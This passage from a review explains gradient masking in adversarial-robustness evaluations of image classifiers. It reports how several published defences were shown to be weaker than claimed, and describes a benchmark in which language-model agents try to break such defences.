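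A warning sign shows that an attack is poor, but not that the model is vulnerable, since a badly tuned attack on a robust model can produce the same results. The absence of all five signs doesn't prove that the attack is good. Athalye and colleagues cautioned that the list might not cover every case of masking.

### A defence that showed none of the signs

Researchers nevertheless began to treat the list as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, cite eight papers that used it this way, and offer a counterexample called Parametric Noise Injection. This defence adds fresh noise to a network's weights or intermediate values each time the network runs:

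ṽ = v + α · η

Here v is the original value, η is random noise scaled to the spread of the values in that layer, and α is a noise strength that the network learns during adversarial training. The defence's inventors had checked for the five signs and found none.

Popovic and colleagues trained networks adversarially on ImageNet photographs, with and without noise in the weights. They then attacked the noisy networks, first with ordinary projected gradient descent and then with Expectation over Transformation (EOT), which averages the gradient over many random draws. The table shows accuracy in percent under ten attack steps.

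| Network | Budget | No noise | Noise, ordinary attack | Noise, EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 2/255 | 65.44 | 70.26 | 62.70 |
| ResNet-50, 100 classes | 4/255 | 50.94 | 60.60 | 44.50 |
| Vision transformer, 1,000 classes | 2/255 | 42.33 | 44.84 | 40.60 |
| Vision transformer, 1,000 classes | 4/255 | 27.24 | 31.07 | 25.90 |

The noise seemed to make every network more robust, but under expectation over transformation (EOT), each noisy network did worse than its noise-free counterpart. The apparent gain therefore came from the noise weakening the ordinary attack.

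The five signs probably didn't reveal the masking because it was only partial. Adversarial training had made these networks fairly robust, and the noise hid only another 4 to 16 percentage points of errors. An attack weakened by that amount can still behave as expected. For example, more steps still did more damage to the noisy ResNet-50 at a budget of 4/255, where a single step left 71.24% accuracy and ten steps left 60.60%.

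Popovic and colleagues relied on the inventors' report that the defence had passed the checklist, and did not report the full set of checks on their own ImageNet networks. They recommend adding EOT to the checklist, but acknowledge that even this may not catch every case.

### What AutoAttack tests

A checklist still leaves evaluators to choose and tune their own attacks, and a poor choice makes a defence look good. Croce and Hein assembled AutoAttack in 2020 to remove most of these choices. The standard version runs four attacks with fixed settings, and an image counts as correctly classified only if it survives all of them. Each attack addresses a different weakness of ordinary projected gradient descent:

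- APGD-CE follows the gradient of the usual loss but adjusts its own step size. It should catch models that survived only because an evaluator chose a bad step size.
- APGD-T aims at particular wrong labels and uses a loss made from ratios of differences between logits. Multiplying all the logits by the same number leaves these ratios unchanged, so the very large logits that protected distilled networks no longer help.
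- FAB-T looks for the smallest change that reaches a wrong label, instead of raising the loss as far as possible within a fixed budget. Its designers reported that it worked against masked gradients.
- The Square Attack searches at random without a gradient, so it should catch models whose gradients mislead the other three.

AutoAttack also has a version for randomised models, which combines APGD with EOT but leaves out FAB-T and the Square Attack. If the standard version detects randomness, it prints a warning and continues. Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, say that this warning is easy to miss and that they had themselves used AutoAttack on randomised defences without realising it could fail.

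### A differentiable front end that misled AutoAttack

Boytsov and colleagues put a small denoising network in front of a trained classifier. The denoiser is fully differentiable and has a shortcut from its input to its output, a design that normally helps gradients pass through. They froze the classifier and trained the denoiser on adversarial examples, with a very low learning rate and for at most one pass over the data. The denoiser hardly changed the images, so the combined model was about as accurate on unaltered images as the classifier alone.

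Yet the denoiser had a large effect on gradient attacks. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary ResNet-18 classifier had 0% accuracy under projected gradient descent with 50 steps and five restarts, and 88% with the denoiser in front. Boytsov and colleagues checked the gradients of a larger network and found no infinite or undefined values and no sign that the gradients had vanished. Even so, following the gradients did not lead the attack to the adversarial examples. The paper doesn't explain why such brief training has this effect.

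The Square Attack still reduced this model to 1% accuracy, so the complete AutoAttack would have exposed it. Boytsov and colleagues then combined three such models and picked one at random for each answer. The Square Attack keeps a change only if it lowers the correct class's margin, and the random choice interferes with this because the margin also varies with the model that answers. When three ordinary ResNet-18 classifiers without denoisers were combined in the same way, the Square Attack left 76% accuracy, but projected gradient descent left only 2%. The random choice therefore protected against the Square Attack but not against gradient attacks, which the denoisers were needed to stop.

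The combination worked best with classifiers that had first been adversarially trained at a small budget of 2/255. The table shows the percentage of 500 CIFAR-10 images still classified correctly at an attack budget of 8/255. The figures from APGD to the Square Attack are cumulative, and the last row shows the result of a separate adaptive attack.

| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
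| None | 95.2 | 94.4 |
| APGD, usual loss | 92.6 | 93.8 |
| APGD, logit ratios | 92.4 | 92.4 |
| FAB-T | 92.4 | not used |
| Square Attack | 41.0 | 90.8 |
| Transfer from the classifier without its denoiser | 15.2 | 18.2 |

The 90.8% is far above the best CIFAR-10 result on RobustBench, although RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models.

Because the denoiser barely changes the image, an adaptive attacker can ignore it, make adversarial examples on the bare classifier and submit them to the complete model. On the models without adversarial training, Boytsov and colleagues used Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), replacing the complete model's gradient with the bare classifier's. This reduced the accuracy of the random combination of three ResNet-18 models to 3%.

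Athalye and colleagues' warning signs would have helped here. As the budget grew, accuracy fell much more slowly than it did for ordinary adversarially trained networks, and it stayed above zero even at a budget of 1, which lets the attacker set every pixel to any value. The Square Attack also beat the gradient attacks on the single model. On an ordinary adversarially trained ResNet-18, by contrast, the true gradient gave a stronger attack than estimated gradients did, as expected when the gradient is usable. The attacks left 42% and 53% accuracy, respectively.

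Randomness alone did not defeat AutoAttack. Boytsov and colleagues also tested a random combination of three adversarially trained networks of different designs, without denoisers. The networks averaged 30% accuracy when attacked separately. The combination had 64% accuracy under ordinary projected gradient descent, but 29% under AutoAttack with EOT.

### "Ensemble everything everywhere"

The defence called "Ensemble everything everywhere", by Fort and Lakshminarayanan, had more than a high AutoAttack score in its favour. It shows the network several copies of an image at different resolutions, with random noise added to each. It also attaches a small classifier to each of several layers and combines their scores by a rule called CrossMax:

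1. For each layer, subtract that layer's highest score from all its scores, so that a very confident layer can't dominate.
2. For each class, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives it.
3. Sort each class's scores across the layers and return the third highest.

The defence needs no adversarial training, and its designers reported 72% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100. They also ran an attack with no limit on the size of the changes, starting from a blank image with "cat" as the target class, and it produced something that looked like a cat. Many robust models have gradients that are interpretable in this way. The pictures also suggested that an attacker could use the gradient, at least over large changes.

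Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, found two reasons to doubt the original evaluation. They plotted the loss over a two-dimensional slice of the space of images, with one direction leading to an adversarial example and the other chosen at random. The surface was covered in sharp spikes. Fixing the defence's random choices made it much smoother, but it still had a pronounced dip that could trap an attack.

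They then used a test by Zimmermann and colleagues that checks the attack instead of the defence. The evaluator replaces the network's last layer with one trained so that every test image is certain to have an adversarial example nearby, which a competent attack should find. The attack from the original evaluation passed this test only 60% of the time. The test gives more direct evidence than the five warning signs because the evaluator knows that an adversarial example exists.

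CrossMax passes on only one of the ranked scores for each class, and a small change to the image can alter which one, so its gradient is a poor guide for an attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced CrossMax with a plain average of the layers' scores, made adversarial examples on this easier version and used them against the original defence. The table shows how accuracy fell on 100 test images at a budget of 8/255. From projected gradient descent onwards, each row adds to the attack in the row above.

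| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9 | 64.1 |
| AutoAttack | 61.8 | 47.9 |
| Projected gradient descent, 500 steps | 54.0 | 34.6 |
| Examples made without CrossMax | 32.6 | 22.2 |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| More draws, adjusted steps, a loss on the logits | 11.3 | 13.8 |

Part of the team had independently built a second attack. Like the first, it averaged gradients and removed CrossMax, but it began with perturbations up to three times the permitted size and gradually shrank them to the real limit. Accuracy under this attack was 13.8% on CIFAR-10 and 15.9% on CIFAR-100. Using the more successful attack for each image lowered accuracy to 10.9% and 13.6%.

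The defence may still add a little robustness, since comparable attacks leave ordinary networks with almost none. Zhang and colleagues tested models trained with the published code, not the larger or adversarially trained versions whose weights the designers had not released. But the results show that interpretable gradients do not prove robustness. ME-Net also had interpretable gradients but was only moderately robust.

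An evaluator can also make a defence look weaker than it is. In the first version of their report, Zhang and colleagues ran several attacks in sequence and measured each one's changes from the previous one's output instead of from the original image, so the total change could reach ten times the permitted budget. Fort found the error. For the corrected attack, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and checked them with a separate program, which would catch this kind of mistake in any evaluation.

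### Measuring masking by degree

Parametric Noise Injection hid some of a network's errors, while the denoising front end hid nearly all of them. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (Gomes, 2022) accordingly treats masking as a matter of degree. It proposes several ways to measure masking on CIFAR-10 classifiers, and two of these methods worked best.

One test measures the cosine similarity between the change found by the fast gradient sign method and the change found by ten steps of projected gradient descent. It is 1 if both attacks move the image in the same direction and close to 0 if the directions are unrelated. The other test, called collinearity, measures the average cosine similarity between the changes at successive steps of projected gradient descent. A low value means that the attack keeps changing direction.

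Gomes compared these measures with the gap between a network's accuracy under a single-step attack and its accuracy under AutoAttack. A large gap suggests that the gradient at the image is misleading. The table gives results for six networks at a budget of 8/255.

| Network | Single step, % | AutoAttack, % | Cosine similarity | Collinearity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 43.0 | 0.0 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
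| Single-step adversarial training, budget 16/255 | 77.0 | 0.0 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Multi-step adversarial training, budget 8/255 | 35.0 | 27.5 | 0.72 | 0.59 |
| Adversarial Weight Perturbation | 64.0 | 57.0 | 0.72 | 0.61 |
| Adversarial Interpolation | 76.0 | 39.0 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Feature Scatter | 71.5 | 39.0 | 0.48 | 0.31 |

The measures separate the two multi-step and weight-perturbation networks from Adversarial Interpolation and Feature Scatter, two published defences that Gomes suspected of gradient masking. Adversarial Interpolation also showed one of the five warning signs by keeping 4% accuracy under an attack with no limit.

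The ordinary network scores as low as the one that masks its gradient most, yet it is clearly not robust, because projected gradient descent reduces its accuracy to zero. The measures therefore track how quickly the gradient changes direction, which is not quite the same as masking. Gomes also found that typical values depend on the network's design, so an evaluator needs a robust network of the same design for comparison.

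Both measures also require projected gradient descent to move the image. In the rounded 100-pixel model it never does, so there are no directions to compare and the cosine similarity is undefined.

Successive gradients can also have low similarity in a network that seems robust. At the start of an attack on Durgule's clothing-image classifiers, this similarity averaged 0.758 for the network trained at a budget of 0.1 and 0.198 for the one trained at 0.2. Yet under attack at a budget of 0.2, the first network's accuracy was 8.35% and the second's was 68.24%. Durgule used only projected gradient descent, so the gradients of the apparently stronger network may still be partly masked.

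### How researchers checked for masking in 2026

In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) tested kernel machines, which classify an image by its similarity to the training images. These models often resisted attacks better than ordinary neural networks. To check whether masking explained this, Yadav and colleagues compared a white-box attack, projected gradient descent, with a black-box attack, simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation (SPSA), which estimates gradients from the model's outputs.

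Yadav and colleagues found no general sign of masking, with one clear exception. Laplacian random feature classifiers, which approximate one type of kernel machine, were much less accurate under SPSA than under white-box attacks. These classifiers multiply the image by random numbers from a distribution that occasionally produces very large values. The researchers think these values make the gradient uninformative, and that SPSA avoids the problem by comparing points some distance apart.

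The check gives weaker support to the other models' results. All the attacks on images, including SPSA and the one component of AutoAttack that the team ran, used the same cross-entropy loss. If that loss were nearly flat around an image, the white-box and black-box attacks could both fail, and comparing them would not show whether the gradient was hidden. One type of kernel machine kept 73.4% accuracy on handwritten Japanese characters at a perturbation budget of 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained convolutional network. This result is striking enough that the kernel machine should also be tested with an attack that uses a loss computed directly on the logits.

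Kang and Baek (2026), in *Fluently Lying*, found a possible sign of a hidden gradient in an object detector built from spiking neurons, which send all-or-nothing pulses. Ten steps of projected gradient descent reduced the detector's accuracy score by 92.0%, but a stronger attack, APGD with 100 steps, reduced it by only 89.4%.

Kang and Baek argue that the detector's gradients are still informative. Adversarial examples made on other detectors did little damage to this one, whereas transferred examples often work better than direct attacks when a model masks its gradients. Adding a term to disturb the neurons' internal state made the standard attack slightly more effective on this detector and had no measurable effect on three others. The attack also removed steadily more detections as the number of steps increased.

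The last point largely explains the reversal. The attack was designed to lower the detector's confidence in all its detections, not its accuracy. The stronger attack did this much better, removing 89.0% of detections, compared with 29.0% for the weaker one. Nearly all the detections left by the weaker attack were wrong. The warning signs assume that the attack targets the quantity the evaluator measures, and this one did not. Kang and Baek ran no query attacks and did not use the full AutoAttack, so they have not ruled out some masking.

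The same evaluation mistake has appeared in privacy research. In a model inversion attack, someone with access to a face classifier uses its gradient to reconstruct recognisable faces of people in its training data. Researchers had usually tested defences with a fixed attack, even when the defence changed the gradients the attack relied on. In *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff*, Smith, Torp and Breuer (2026) changed the attack's loss, raised its learning rate tenfold, and left the rest of the attack as it was.

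One attack loss sets the label for the targeted person to about 1.05 instead of 1, and the labels for everyone else slightly below zero. The derivative with respect to the target's logit is the probability minus the label, so it approaches −0.05 instead of zero as the probability approaches 1. The attack therefore keeps a usable gradient even when the classifier is already confident.

The table shows the percentage of reconstructions that a separate classifier recognised as the targeted person, for one network type and one face dataset.

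| Defence | Standard attack | Best adapted attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82.3 | 96.9 |
| NegLS | 10.5 | 69.2 |
| Trap-MID | 40.1 | 87.3 |

The adapted attack also did better on the undefended network, so the standard attack was weak even without masking. But the increase was much larger for the two defences, which suggests that they had mainly obstructed the standard attack. They still gave some protection, since both leaked less than the undefended network under the adapted attack. Smith and colleagues themselves draw the comparison with adversarial examples and recommend testing privacy defences against attackers who adapt to them.

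### AI agents that attack defences

Zhang and colleagues wrote that breaking a defence now takes only the careful use of known methods, not new ideas. If so, AI agents might be suited to much of this work. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether language models can do it unaided. The agent receives a paper describing a defence, along with its code, and has to produce images that fool the defence. A program scores the attack by measuring the defence's accuracy on those images.

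The team searched 612,495 research papers for defences and narrowed them down to 211 suitable papers with public code. Most of the code still did not run after a few hours' work. The final collection has 51 implementations from 46 papers, plus 24 defences from a self-study course, rewritten to be as easy to analyse as possible.

An agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the course exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. An agent using another model did best on the real implementations, breaking 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. The exercises are also versions of published defences, so the gap suggests that disorganised research code caused much of the difficulty.

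Carlini and colleagues considered whether the models had already seen published attacks on some of these defences, but found that even giving a model the relevant attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate. They also warned that breaking a defence in the benchmark doesn't establish whether the original defence was sound, because some implementations are simplified or have poor settings.

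These results date from March 2025. AI agents have since become much better at long programming tasks, so the 21% is a poor guide to what they can do now. If an agent could reliably break weak defences, designers could test their work against adaptive attacks before publishing it. But an agent's attack, like any other, might fail because the attack is weak rather than because the defence is robust. The evaluator would still need a check such as Zimmermann and colleagues' planted examples to show that the agent could have succeeded.
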